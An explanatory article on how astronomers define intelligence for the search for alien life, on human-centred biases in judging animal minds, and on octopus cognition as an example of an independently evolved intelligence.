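# Intelligence as a category for alien life, and the human bias in how it is defined

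## What do scientists mean when they call alien life intelligent?

Scientists who look for life beyond Earth commonly sort it into intelligent life and everything else. Astronomers call an alien species intelligent if it can build technology that a telescope might pick up from far away. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word, which covers any being that reasons, learns and solves hard problems. Under the astronomers' definition, an animal in a distant ocean might solve difficult problems, teach its young and remember individuals for decades, and still not count as intelligent because its species could never build a transmitter.

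The narrow meaning comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, which in practice is a search for signs of technology beyond Earth. Dunér (2017), in *On the Plausibility of Intelligent Life on Other Worlds*, traces it to 1959, when Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison explained that radio telescopes could detect artificial transmissions from other stars. The American astronomer Frank Drake listened for such transmissions for several weeks in 1960. The most comprehensive search since then, Breakthrough Listen, began in July 2015 with a ten-year commitment of $100 million. MacMahon and Czech (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, report that it had stored about 31 petabytes (31 million gigabytes) of data by March 2026. Nobody has found a transmission, or any other sign of life beyond Earth, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *I'm very optimistic there's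 life out there* (2026).

Scientists searching for intelligent alien life look for technosignatures, which are observable signs of technology, such as a narrow-band radio signal (one confined to a very thin slice of frequencies) or the waste heat of large-scale energy use. The astronomer Jill Tarter coined the word in 2007, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026). The related term "biosignature" means a sign of any kind of life, such as certain mixtures of gases in a planet's atmosphere.

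Scientists have a good practical reason to search for technology. The astronomer Jason Wright argues in *Taxonomy and Jargon in SETI as an Interdisciplinary Field of Study* (2018) that a narrow-band signal is easier to detect than photosynthesis on a distant planet, and much harder to explain away. Biosignatures can be harder to interpret. On the planet K2-18b, for example, astronomers reported hints of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes overwhelmingly from marine plankton. Other researchers have since suggested ways for the gas to form without life, and Vidal and colleagues call the case for life there highly speculative.

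### Intelligence in the Drake equation

Drake drew up his well-known equation in 1961, as the agenda for a small meeting at the Green Bank observatory in West Virginia. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* defines R as the number of suitable stars that form each year, fp as the fraction of them with planets, ne as the number of planets per system with an environment suitable for life, and fl as the fraction of those planets on which life appears. The fraction of living worlds on which intelligent life emerges is fi, and fc is the fraction of civilisations that develop a technology producing detectable signs. L is the average number of years they keep producing those signs. Multiplying these terms gives an estimate of N, the number of civilisations producing detectable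 signs at a given time, much as multiplying a university's yearly intake by the length of the degree gives an estimate of its enrolment. The people at Green Bank guessed that roughly one new transmitting society appears per year, which makes N roughly equal to L. Estimates of N have since ranged from 1 to several million.

Astronomers can now make reasonable estimates of the fraction of stars with planets, but they have no comparable estimate for fi, the fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligent life emerges. In *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, the astrobiologist Julia DeMarines (2026) calls fi the least constrained of the Drake equation's biological terms. Part of the difficulty is that people define intelligence differently. In *Reflections on the Equation*, Drake (2013) wrote that many species on Earth are already intelligent and use tools. Marino (2015), in *Fraction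 of life-bearing planets on which intelligent life emerges*, goes further and treats intelligence as continuous across all animal life. If that is right, fi may be close to the fraction of life-bearing planets that have animals.

Suppose that out of 1,000 living worlds, 100 have clever animals, and one of those worlds also has a species that builds radios. If "intelligent" means clever, fi is 0.1 and fc is 0.01. If it means able to build radios, fi is 0.001 and fc is 1. The product is 0.001 either way, so the choice of definition doesn't affect N, but it changes the estimate of how common intelligence is by a factor of a hundred.

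### A definition for astronomers

In January 2018 Tarter, who had led the SETI Institute's research centre for 35 years, told a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that her field should drop the name SETI and speak of a search for technosignatures. She argued that nobody can define intelligence, and "we sure as hell don't know how to detect it remotely". Researchers look for technology and use it as a proxy for intelligence. *'Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence' Needs a New Name, SETI Pioneer Says* (Cofield, 2018) reported the talk.

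A few months later Drake suggested that a committee standardise the field's vocabulary, and Tarter became one of its six members. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) defines intelligence, for use in the acronym, as "the quality of being able to deliberately engineer technology which might be detectable" with astronomers' methods. It describes definitions of intelligence as "slippery" and much broader than technology, and advises against using "intelligent" as a general synonym for "technological". The committee kept the name SETI anyway because it was too well entrenched, which was the opposite of what Tarter had asked for. The report is a compromise, however, and notes that some members hold more nuanced views.

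The people who use the narrow definition know that it is narrow, but it works as a practical rule for telescope users. In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017) noted that it excludes many other forms of intelligence, perhaps including some that humans cannot imagine.

The word "deliberately" makes this definition less clear-cut than it looks, however. The committee also defined technology as the physical result of deliberate engineering, and "artificial" as the opposite of natural, meaning a product of deliberate engineering. All of these definitions depend on intention, which a telescope cannot measure. Wright and colleagues admitted that a beaver's dam or the tunnels under an anthill are "somewhat ambiguous" under their definitions. Tarter made the same distinction in her talk, saying that living things in general modify their surroundings in detectable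 ways, but not deliberately.

The philosopher Lukáš Likavčan thinks the boundary between biosignatures and technosignatures may not hold. Likavčan (2026), *Substrate-Agnostic 3x*, starts from niche construction, the biologists' term for organisms altering their environment and so changing the evolutionary pressures on themselves, as corals, worms and snails do. He treats technosignatures as a special case of niche construction, and the boundary looks to him like "an artifact of disciplinary convention". His boldest suggestion is that any niche construction might count as a technosignature, though he says this needs a sufficiently generous definition.

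This blurred boundary matters little for radio searches, because no animal besides humans transmits carrier waves, but it matters more for fainter traces such as nitrogen pollution. DeMarines cites a reconstruction in which humans released 70 to 84 percent of their total reactive nitrogen before industrialisation, starting with the first farms about 8,000 years ago. Those farmers didn't know they were changing the planet's chemistry, but Tarter's definition of technology would include their nitrogen because it covers unintended consequences. A distant astronomer would still have missed it, because in the model DeMarines cites, the disruption becomes detectable in a planet's atmosphere only when the population reaches 30 to 100 billion.

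The word "able" is awkward too. Humans in 1800 had the same brains as humans in 1950 but no radio. If the committee's definition includes abilities that a species has not yet used, it is a claim about minds that no observer could check from another star. If it includes only what a species can build at the time, humans became intelligent about a century ago, and Aristotle and Newton would not qualify. The committee did not settle this, and it probably did not need to for its purposes.

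### What depends on the label

The label also has effects outside the observatory. NASA's 2015 astrobiology strategy declared that "Traditional SETI is not part of astrobiology", a statement that *SETI is Part of Astrobiology* (Wright, 2018) set out to rebut. The separation persists in what scientists work on. DeMarines counted the sessions at the 2026 Astrobiology Science Conference, the field's largest meeting, and found 23 on biosignatures, one on technosignatures and none on intelligence as a subject in its own right. She blames this partly on the 2018 definition, which folded the study of intelligence into the study of technology. The count is consistent with her explanation but doesn't prove it, because most of the money already goes to biosignatures, and a subject with no agreed way to measure anything would struggle to get sessions under any definition.

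The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body based in Paris, has kept a voluntary code since 1989 on what scientists should do if they detect extraterrestrial intelligence. The current version is the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June 2026. Under the Declaration, discoverers should check a candidate with independent facilities and, once they have confirmed it, promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Nobody should reply until international consultations have taken place.

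A footnote limits the Declaration to the search for intelligent extraterrestrial life and expressly excludes "extraterrestrial life in general". It defines technosignatures and adds that they "would indicate the presence of intelligent extraterrestrial life", but it does not define "intelligent".

If a probe found animals swimming under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, the Declaration would probably not apply to them unless they built things, however clever they were. A determined reader could argue that it covers clever animals because they are intelligent life, and the text gives no way to decide. The drafters had sensible reasons for their limits, since a rule about replies is of little use for microbes. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) also note in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that NASA-led groups are working separately on how to announce biosignatures. Neither effort would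 clearly cover clever animals without machines.

The definition of technosignatures got some scrutiny because the drafting group specifically asked for better wording. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that the update had involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues report that the invitation to the main consultation, in August 2025, went to more than 350 people, but only 30 answered the questions on content.

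Inferring "the presence of" intelligent life from technology is also a little hasty, because machines can outlast their makers. Tarter wrote in 2007 that a technosignature would let us infer intelligent technologists "at least at some time", wording that *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) reproduces. The nomenclature committee also allowed that technology need not have a biological origin.

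### Three meanings in one word

People sometimes use "intelligence" to mean technology, and SETI has made this the official meaning. They also use it to mean cognitive ability: solving problems, learning and adjusting behaviour flexibly, with or without machines. Dunér argues that the search should focus on cognitive ability, and proposes looking for "extraterrestrial cognitive flexibility". He also thinks technology is good evidence of particular mental skills, because a species could not invent advanced devices without imagining things that are absent, or cooperate on them without understanding other minds. That sounds plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only one species.

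People also use "intelligent" to mean sentient, or capable of conscious experiences that feel like something, such as pain or pleasure. Neither technology nor problem-solving guarantees sentience, but writers easily shift to this meaning. Dunér, for example, describes the study of cognition in the universe as a search for the conditions of awareness and self-awareness, and treats these as other names for cognition. Yet he also describes cognition as processing sensory input for action, which doesn't require the processing to feel like anything.

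Technology, learning and conscious experience need not occur together, at least in principle. An automatic beacon with no conscious experience might go on transmitting for a million years after its builders died. Whales and dolphins learn and solve problems but build nothing that a telescope could see. A simple animal might feel pain but learn very little.

All three occur together in humans, which can lead people to expect the same combination elsewhere. Anthropocentrism is the habit of judging other beings by human traits, and Wright thought the word "intelligence" so anthropocentric that "Search for Extraterrestrial Technologies" might have been a better name for SETI. Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. If it extends to minds, the human combination might also appear on other worlds. Drake leaned towards this view. He expected evolutionary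 lines to progress towards intelligence and technology, with one species always getting there first and wrongly thinking itself rare. Marino lists progressive evolution among the outdated ideas that she says the field should give up.

### What the concept is for

Which meaning is best depends on what people want the category for, and with alien life they want to find it, predict what it can do, and decide how to treat it. The 2018 committee wrote its definition for finding alien life, so it serves astronomers best there. If a signal arrives, people will also want to know whether the senders can plan, cooperate or make sense of an answer, and the label "intelligent" will be useful only so far as it helps them guess. As for how to treat alien life, the Declaration ties its rule about replies to technology, but someone who cares mainly about suffering would start from sentience and want to know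 whether the senders, or the animals under the ice, can feel anything.

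## How do human-centred habits distort judgments of other minds?

Anyone who finds an unfamiliar animal, whether in a rainforest or under the ice of Europa, will judge its mind with habits formed among other people. Those habits have misled psychologists and biologists about animals on Earth for more than a century, and that record is the best available guide to how people might misjudge life elsewhere. People overlook abilities that look unlike their own, and they also see human minds in things that have none.

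### Moving the line

Biologists once thought that only humans used tools. In 1960 Jane Goodall described chimpanzees making tools from sticks to draw termites out of a nest. Crows on the Pacific island of New Caledonia also make tools, trimming twigs with their beaks to pull insects out of logs, and in laboratory experiments they have used a short stick to fetch the longer one they needed to reach food. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum tells this history in an extract from *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021) on Literary Hub.

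Tool use could no longer separate humans from other animals, so people who wanted a boundary had to put it somewhere else. The 2018 SETI definition puts it at technology that astronomers might detect, which no other animal builds. The committee had a practical reason for its choice, but people also move the boundary without noticing. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam describe the usual sequence in *What is intelligent life?* An animal does something unexpected and observers call it intelligent. Once somebody explains how the animal does it, the surprise wears off and the observers decide that it was only programming. When a person does something tactical, observers credit a brain that has worked out the consequences, but when ants do the same thing by responding to chemical signals, observers don't count it as intelligence.

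People are sometimes right to decide that an animal's feat shows less intelligence than it first seemed to. Ground squirrels in California chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their bodies, which disguises their scent from the snakes. The same squirrels freeze in front of cars, because keeping still hides them from their natural predators. Desmond and Haslam point out that both behaviours usually keep a squirrel alive, and that people call the use of snakeskin clever because it surprises them.

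Kershenbaum argues that human-centred judgments of intelligence are circular, because people who assume that intelligence is whatever humans have will always find that humans have the most of it. Humans may well be more intelligent than jellyfish, as almost everybody believes, but this definition can't be used as evidence for that.

### Tests built for human hands and eyes

An animal can also fail a test because the equipment doesn't suit its body. In 1929 the psychologists Robert and Ada Yerkes took one gibbon's performance with a bolted food box as a sign of clear inferiority to the great apes. Gibbons' long, hooked hands suit swinging from branches but make it hard to pick up a string lying flat on a table. In 1967 Benjamin Beck tested four gibbons on string-pulling problems with the ends of the strings raised. All four got the banana in the simple arrangements and in the hardest one,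 where they had to pull the tied end of a string and let the food move away before it came closer. Only one gibbon, a female, failed any problem, and that one was of middling difficulty. Beck thought the gibbons had matched or even outperformed the chimpanzees Wolfgang Köhler had studied decades earlier.

The result was more mixed than the clear success for the gibbons described in Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart*. All four also pulled a string with no food attached, and in 11 of the 12 hardest trials that they solved, they first pulled the wrong end. Beck had removed a handicap, but he could not show how well the gibbons understood what they were doing.

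Elephants had a similar problem with sticks. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) tested two females aged 33 and 61 and a seven-year-old male called Kandula at the National Zoo in Washington. The researchers first put fruit out of reach beyond the bars and supplied bamboo sticks. The elephants scratched themselves and hit the floor with the sticks, but none reached for the fruit with one. The researchers then hung a branch baited with fruit from an overhead cable outdoors and provided something sturdy to stand on. In his seventh session, Kandula rolled a plastic cube under the branch, stepped onto it with his front feet and took the food. The next day he used the cube nine times to reach food and other things. When the researchers later hid the cube, he looked for it, and when they took it away, he used a tractor tyre.

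Foerder and colleagues think the elephants failed to reach food with a stick because of how they use their trunks. An elephant finds food by smell and touch with the tip of its trunk, which curls back and may close when it grips a stick. This explains Kandula's failure well, but not that of the females, who could have pushed an aluminium tub under the food and never tried in 28 sessions. One of them, Kandula's mother, had moved objects and stood on them to reach things several times in her youth. She evidently had the ability and didn't use it, so a failed test is weak evidence that an animal lacks an ability. Kandula's "insight", as the paper's title has it, is also open to dispute, since he already knew how to stand on a tub and had played with the cube.

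A parrot can easily pull up a reward that hangs from a branch on a string by holding the string against the branch with its foot. Finches do this badly, but Inference's *The Smart Set* warns against drawing conclusions from that about their understanding of cause and effect. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* adds that researchers often compare animals with human infants or children on tasks that favour human strengths.

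Researchers who rely on sight themselves tend to design visual tests. *Visual Cues Given by Humans Are Not Sufficient for Asian Elephants* reports that elephants failed to find hidden food by following visual cues, including pointing. This visibly frustrated their keepers, or mahouts, who said they pointed things out to the elephants every day. The elephants could follow spoken commands, so in daily life they may have been listening more than looking.

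The best-known visual test uses a mirror. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup anaesthetised chimpanzees and marked an eyebrow ridge and an ear, which they could see only in a mirror. When they later saw their reflections, they touched the marks, and many psychologists have taken this as a sign of self-recognition. Monkeys ignored the marks. Gallup made the marks odourless so that only the mirror could reveal them. This was a sensible control for chimpanzees, but it removed the clue that an animal guided by smell would be most likely to notice. If a dog or a bat ignores the mark, it may have no sense of self, or it may not recognise anyone by sight.

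Animals that rely mainly on senses other than sight can still pass the mirror test. Foerder and colleagues list mirror self-recognition among the abilities that earlier researchers had demonstrated in elephants. Passing the test is therefore much more informative than failing it.

### Minds at walking pace

Speed also affects whether people think something has a mind. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reported four studies in which people attributed the most mind to things that moved at about human speed.

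In the first study, 240 students and passers-by rated 22 things, including animals, plants and a rock, for speed and for how much they seemed to have a mind, by marking a 115-millimetre line. Humans averaged 108 for mind, Venus flytraps 32 and rocks 6. The more an animal's speed differed from a human's, whether faster or slower, the less mind people attributed to it. Brain weight did not predict the ratings.

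People already have opinions about sloths and wolves, so in the second study Morewedge and colleagues used unfamiliar things. They showed 63 students films of robots, animated shapes and action figures at slow, medium and fast speeds, with the medium speed close to a human walking rhythm. The students judged the same figures to be more conscious, thoughtful and intelligent at medium speed. For the third study, actors walked down a city street at about 0.7, 1.35 or 2 metres per second. Forty-nine students rated the normal-speed walkers as smarter and more competent than the slow and fast walkers.

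In the fourth study, 94 students watched a film in which a purple blob oozed along a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob always moved at the same speed, while the animated people behind it moved slowly, normally or fast. The students attributed more mind to the blob when its pace matched that of the people. Since the blob's own speed never changed, they were comparing it with human movement. The effect was small, at about 4 percent of the variation in the ratings, and only just reached statistical significance.

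With human walkers, the speed effect looks mostly like a preference for people who seem normal. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, showed the street videos to 51 students and asked about both pleasant and unpleasant traits. If people walking at normal speed seemed to have more mind, they should have seemed better at everything a mind can do, including deceiving people. Instead, students rated them higher on traits such as planning and warmth, and lower on the group of negative traits that included deceptiveness and irritability. A second study with 96 students found the same pattern, and general liking for the walker statistically accounted for it. Hernandez and colleagues did not test robots, animals or blobs, so the speed effects found with those may still be about mind.

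Morewedge and colleagues suggest that a plant in a time-lapse film might seem to want sunlight, although hardly anyone thinks so when watching it in real time. People could likewise fail to see wants in an alien organism that took a month to respond to something. The evidence comes from the first impressions of laypeople, mostly students. A biologist with a year of recordings would probably judge better, but only if someone had thought the organism worth recording for that long.

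### The ladder and the idealised human

Early researchers of animal minds tried to rank species by intelligence, an idea they took from Aristotle's "ladder of life", which put humans at the top and other animals on the rungs below. According to the encyclopedia entry *Cognition and Intelligence*, specialists have since replaced the ladder with a branching tree, on which each group evolves its own adaptations.

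Crows outdo most mammals, which doesn't fit a ladder that ranks mammals above birds. The last common ancestor of crows and chimpanzees lived about 320 million years ago, and its other descendants include turtles, canaries and wildebeest. Kershenbaum argues that if crows and chimpanzees had inherited their exceptional abilities from that ancestor, most of these other animals should have them too. The two lineages must therefore have evolved those abilities separately.

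People still talk about evolution as a ladder, even though the theory behind that language has been abandoned. *Intelligence in Light of Perspectivalism* (Hoffmann, 2022) argues that scholars should stop using humans as the yardstick for intelligence, yet it refers to moving "up on the tree of life". Drake likewise expected evolutionary lines to progress towards intelligence and technology. People who think of evolution as a ladder readily believe a poor test result from a gibbon, because they place gibbons between monkeys and great apes, and they see little need to check the apparatus.

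People also exaggerate how well humans do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of tying a mental ability to an inflated idea of typical human performance and then finding that animals fall short. His main example is theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Researchers on both sides of the debate agree that chimpanzees respond well to what other chimpanzees can see when they are competing, but mostly fail when they need to cooperate. Sceptics, notably the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues, think the chimpanzees may only be reading outward cues such as posture and gaze direction. They reserve the term "theory of mind" for the ability to reason about mental states across very different situations.

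Buckner objects that Povinelli has conceded that even humans don't do this in most everyday dealings with each other. He also questions whether an unreliable judgment shows a lack of ability. A low-ranking animal that flees at the faintest sign of anger will often run when it is in no danger, but it loses little by running and might die if it stayed, so a crude detector may be sensible.

Buckner accepts a partial defence of the sceptics. Povinelli has criticised the habit of treating the human mind as the gold standard, and he would credit a species that could represent only what others see, if it did so robustly. The two sides still disagree about how reliably, and in how many situations, an animal has to succeed. Buckner thinks the sceptics have set both requirements at the highest human level.

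In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) compares how people explain similar behaviour in apes and humans. In the summer of 1996, a three-year-old boy fell about six metres into the primate exhibit at Brookfield Zoo, near Chicago. A gorilla called Binti Jua picked him up, cradled him and carried him to a doorway. Some scientists suggested a confused maternal instinct, because zoo staff had used a stuffed toy to teach her to care for young. De Waal notes that nobody looks for such explanations when a man rescues a dog, although the man might have grown up around a kennel or enjoyed praise for kindness. The difference is partly excusable, since the man can tell people why he did it. But the sceptics proposed their own motive for Binti, with no more evidence for it than for kindness, instead of saying that they lacked evidence about her motives.

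### Seeing minds that are not there

Researchers had reasons to be strict, because anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to beings that may lack them, has misled many people. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. He was watching the people around him, who unknowingly tensed and relaxed as he approached the right number. Hoffmann cites Hans as a case of anthropomorphism, and in the same list he names the body language of horses among the abilities that testers underestimate. Hans is an example of both, since he couldn't do sums but was remarkably good at reading people.

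The standard safeguard against such mistakes is Morgan's canon, a rule the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an action by higher mental processes if they can fairly explain it by "processes which stand lower in the scale of psychological evolution and development". If a dog opens a gate, for example, a researcher should check whether it could have learned to do so by trial and error before concluding that it understands latches.

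Researchers disagree about how much Morgan's canon demands. Many comparative psychologists assume the simpler explanation is true until somebody disproves it. Buckner prefers a weaker reading, in which researchers stay undecided when the evidence fits both the simpler and the more complex explanation. In *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, Curry argues that people have misread the canon as a general ban on mental explanations, when Morgan was warning only against accepting interpretations by default. The entry on the canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a narrower use, in which researchers need to rule out a simple kind of learning only if they have reason to think the species is capable of it. It adds that many philosophers regard the canon as an obstacle to research.

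Astronomers have made a similar mistake. In *Imagining the Alien*, S. G. Djorgovski (2025) recounts how Giovanni Schiaparelli thought he saw a network of lines on Mars in 1877. He called them channels, which translators turned into "canals", and people began to imagine an irrigation system. Other observers saw the lines too. Percival Lowell mapped them from the observatory he founded in Arizona and wrote three books about them. The Mariner spacecraft showed in the 1960s that they were an illusion. Morgan's canon would not have helped Lowell much, because his error began with what he thought he saw, before he interpreted it.

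When radio was new, the inventors Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all thought they had picked up signals from Mars. Djorgovski says Marconi even believed the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. The inventors were listening at a few kilohertz, and radio waves of that frequency cannot get through the Earth's upper atmosphere. Djorgovski concludes that people always expect aliens to communicate with whatever equipment humans have at the time. He extends the point to modern radio searches, which assume that aliens want to announce themselves by means humans could understand, and he thinks this very unlikely. He would rather have computers search large sky surveys for anything unusual. That would reduce the reliance on human guesses about alien behaviour, but people would still have to decide which oddities were artificial.

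De Waal replies that blindness to humanlike traits in other animals, or to animal-like traits in humans, is also a bias, which he calls "anthropodenial". Scientists who avoid anthropomorphism argue that they should assume as little as possible. De Waal answers that when two closely related species behave alike, the smaller assumption is that their mental processes are similar too. He also wants researchers to use anthropomorphism as a source of testable ideas. For example, a researcher who suspects that chimpanzees give false alarms to distract others from stolen food can work out what evidence would demonstrate deception. Experience with the species also matters, because a visitor can mistake a frightened rhesus monkey's grin for delight.

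This argument is persuasive for apes, but it depends on kinship, and an alien would have no kinship with humans. De Waal himself says it is much harder to enter the world of a bat, or of the star-nosed mole, which feels its way with 22 fleshy tentacles around its nostrils. Morgan's canon would also be harder to apply to aliens, because it assumes that researchers know which processes are simple, and they learned this from animals on Earth. De Waal's idea of forming a hypothesis and testing it would still work with creatures that scientists could observe up close, but not with a faint signal from another star.

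### What better tests can remove

Researchers can remove some of these biases. They can raise the strings, replace the stick with a cube, or use smells and sounds instead of pictures. Morewedge and colleagues changed the speed of their films, and a biologist could do the same with recordings of a strange organism to see whether it looks more purposeful at a different speed. Giving people and animals the same tasks and scoring them by the same rules would expose much of the double standard. Buckner takes a related principle from the philosopher David Hume, that any explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both.

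Better tests will not settle what terms like "theory of mind" mean. Buckner notes that after three decades of experiments on theory of mind in animals, the controversy had only deepened, partly because the two sides used the term differently. He doesn't think the choice of definition is arbitrary, since some definitions lead to more fruitful research than others, but researchers have to choose one before the results can count as evidence either way.

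Desmond and Haslam regard "intelligence" as a label for a jumble of separate abilities that happened to help human ancestors survive. These abilities develop together in children, so people who see one expect the others. If a sea otter uses a tool, they may assume without evidence that it can also count or plan ahead. The assumption works well for human strangers, but for an alien it would be a guess, even though the whole point of asking whether the alien is intelligent may have been to predict what else it can do.

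Hoffmann draws the strongest conclusion from the same doubts, arguing that humans have no special claim to be the standard for intelligence because almost all definitions of it share the idea of adapting to the environment. His main example is octopuses, which solve problems and use tools even though their line separated from the human one about 600 million years ago. He also complains that psychologists design tests to measure intelligence and then define intelligence as whatever the tests measure.

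But adaptation alone is far too broad a criterion for intelligence. Grasses have adapted to environments all over the world, as Desmond and Haslam point out, and few people would call them intelligent. Hoffmann also recognises intelligence in octopuses by their curiosity, flexibility and use of tools, qualities that people already admire in themselves, and he excludes a dog's sense of smell. He may be right to exclude it, and some human standard may be unavoidable. Foerder and colleagues could test whether an elephant would fetch a cube to stand on, but no experiment could have settled whether that deserves the word "intelligent" more than following a faint scent does.

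## What does the octopus tell us about intelligence?

Hoffmann's main example of a non-human intelligence, the octopus, is also the animal that writers most often compare to an alien. In *Other Minds* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called it the closest people are likely to come to meeting an intelligent alien. Octopuses are cephalopods, a group of molluscs that includes squid and cuttlefish and is distantly related to snails and clams. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, date the last common ancestor of cephalopods and vertebrates (animals with backbones) to more than 500 million years ago. That ancestor was almost certainly small and simple, so octopuses must have evolved their large brains separately from mammals and birds.

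A few writers have taken the comparison between octopuses and aliens literally. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* (O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann, 2018) mentions a proposal that viruses from space arrived on a meteorite 270 million years ago and gave cephalopods new genes. Octopus evolution can be explained without this, and octopuses are more useful to the study of intelligence as animals whose large brains evolved on Earth separately from ours.

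The way octopuses live also seems unlikely to produce a clever animal. Most live alone, breed once and die soon afterwards, and they give their young little or no care. Basava and colleagues found records of cannibalism in 21 of the 79 cephalopod species they studied. Apes, parrots and crows, by contrast, tend to be social and long-lived. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues suggest in *Grow Smart and Die Young* that the loss of the external shell explains the difference, because it left cephalopods much more exposed to predators, which kept their lives short.

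### A nervous system spread through the arms

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, while a bee or a cockroach has about one million. Relative to body weight, its nervous system is larger than those of fish and reptiles but smaller than those of birds and mammals, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. Most of the neurons are outside the central brain. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, gives 45 to 50 million for the central brain and 120 to 180 million for the two optic lobes, which process vision. The eight arms have about 350 million, so each arm has nearly as many neurons as the central brain.

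Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect an octopus's brain, optic lobes and arms, too few for the brain to receive everything the arms feel or to direct each muscle. An arm has no joints and can bend, stretch or twist at any point along its length, so controlling every detail centrally would also take an enormous amount of computation. Instead, when an octopus reaches for a crab, its brain selects and starts the movement, and circuits in the arm supply the pattern of muscle contractions. The arm needs only to point the right way and move at the right speed. Each sucker also has its own cluster of nerve cells, which controls its grip.

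Researchers worked this out partly by electrically stimulating the highest movement centres in the octopus brain. They could make several arms move at once but not one particular arm, and they could produce the same movement from different spots. They inferred that the octopus brain has no point-by-point map of the body, unlike the human brain, in which neighbouring patches of the motor cortex control neighbouring parts of the body. Other researchers found that for up to three hours after an arm was cut off, its suckers gripped whatever touched them, more strongly than in an intact animal. Pricking a freshly severed arm with a needle made the skin flinch, the arm pull away and the suckers bend towards the needle.

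These experiments show that an arm can act without the brain, but not how often it does so in a living octopus. *The Inner Lives of Cephalopods* (Schnell, Farndale Wright and Clayton, 2023) reports that when octopuses solve some problems, the arms send information to the brain, which combines it with what the octopus sees to guide the arm to a goal. At other times the information seems to stay in the arm. Information also passes between the two sides of the brain, so an octopus that has learned a task with one eye can perform it with the other, though less accurately.

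Carls-Diamante raises the possibility that each arm has its own conscious experiences, but acknowledges growing evidence for a unified octopus mind. Schnell and colleagues think octopuses are probably aware of their arms as a single entity. Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Cephalopod Behavior*, consider the idea of one united field of experience too simplistic for nervous systems so different from ours. The severed arms are weak evidence for separate minds, because local control is common in animals that seem to have only one. A spinal reflex pulls a person's hand away from a hot pan, but few people conclude that the spinal cord feels its own pain. Still, an octopus's problem-solving may take place partly in its arms, and a test based on the assumption that the whole mind is in the brain could miss some of it. Ant colonies pose a more extreme version of this problem.

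### Puzzles, watching and waiting

Octopuses are hard to study in experiments because they grab new objects and often pull until something breaks. Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016) designed a test around this habit in *Pull or Push?*. Seven wild-caught common octopuses first learned to open an L-shaped container with a piece of shrimp inside. The researchers then put up a clear plastic wall with a small, tight hole and pushed one leg of the L through it towards the octopus. Pulling hard would jam the corner in the hole, so the octopus had to lever the container around the bend to get the food.

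Once an animal could do this reliably, Richter and colleagues replaced the clear wall with an opaque one. They then turned the container upside down, and finally presented it in any of four positions at random. To pass each of the early stages, an octopus had to succeed in 80 percent of its trials on three consecutive days. All seven passed every stage, and together they failed only 240 of the 1,469 trials. Five mastered the upside-down container on their first day with it, and six did the same with the random positions.

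The octopuses learned at very different speeds. One took four days to learn to open the container but 24 to get it through the hole, while another took 16 days and seven days. Most slowed down when the task changed and soon recovered. Richter and colleagues concluded that the octopuses had not relied on trial and error, because they thought it would have produced equal performance at every stage. That argument isn't very convincing, because an animal learning by trial and error would also slow down after a change and then improve. The random positions are better evidence of a general method, since the octopuses did about equally well with all four, although they had already practised two of them for days. The seven were also not a random sample, because the researchers had chosen healthy animals that fed readily in captivity.

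About half of common octopuses solve a puzzle box at the first attempt. Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which ones in *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance*. They analysed records of 54 octopuses that fishermen had caught in the Bay of Naples between 2002 and 2004. Each octopus had been tested for 12 days, and one of the tests used a clear box with a live crab inside and three plugs, one to pull, one to unscrew and one to slide.

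Octopuses that were more interested in unfamiliar objects approached the box sooner and were more likely to open it, although the link with success was barely statistically significant. They did not open it any faster. The fastest were those that had learned best in a separate test, where they had to avoid a ball paired with a mild electric shock. Dissegna and colleagues concluded that problem-solving in octopuses is not a single ability, because different traits matter at different stages. When they divided 46 animals into two equal groups, the better problem-solvers were younger and had smaller brains. The difference probably has more to do with age than with brain size, since octopus brains keep growing as the animals get older. Still, it shows that brain size can be a misleading measure of intelligence within a species.

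The most surprising claim about octopuses is that they learn from each other. In *Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris* (1992), Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported training some octopuses to choose a red ball and others a white one, while untrained octopuses watched. When the watchers were alone, they consistently chose the ball they had seen the trained animals choose, and they learned to do so faster than the trained animals had. They still did so five days later. (Octopuses are almost certainly colour-blind, so they must have told the balls apart by brightness.)

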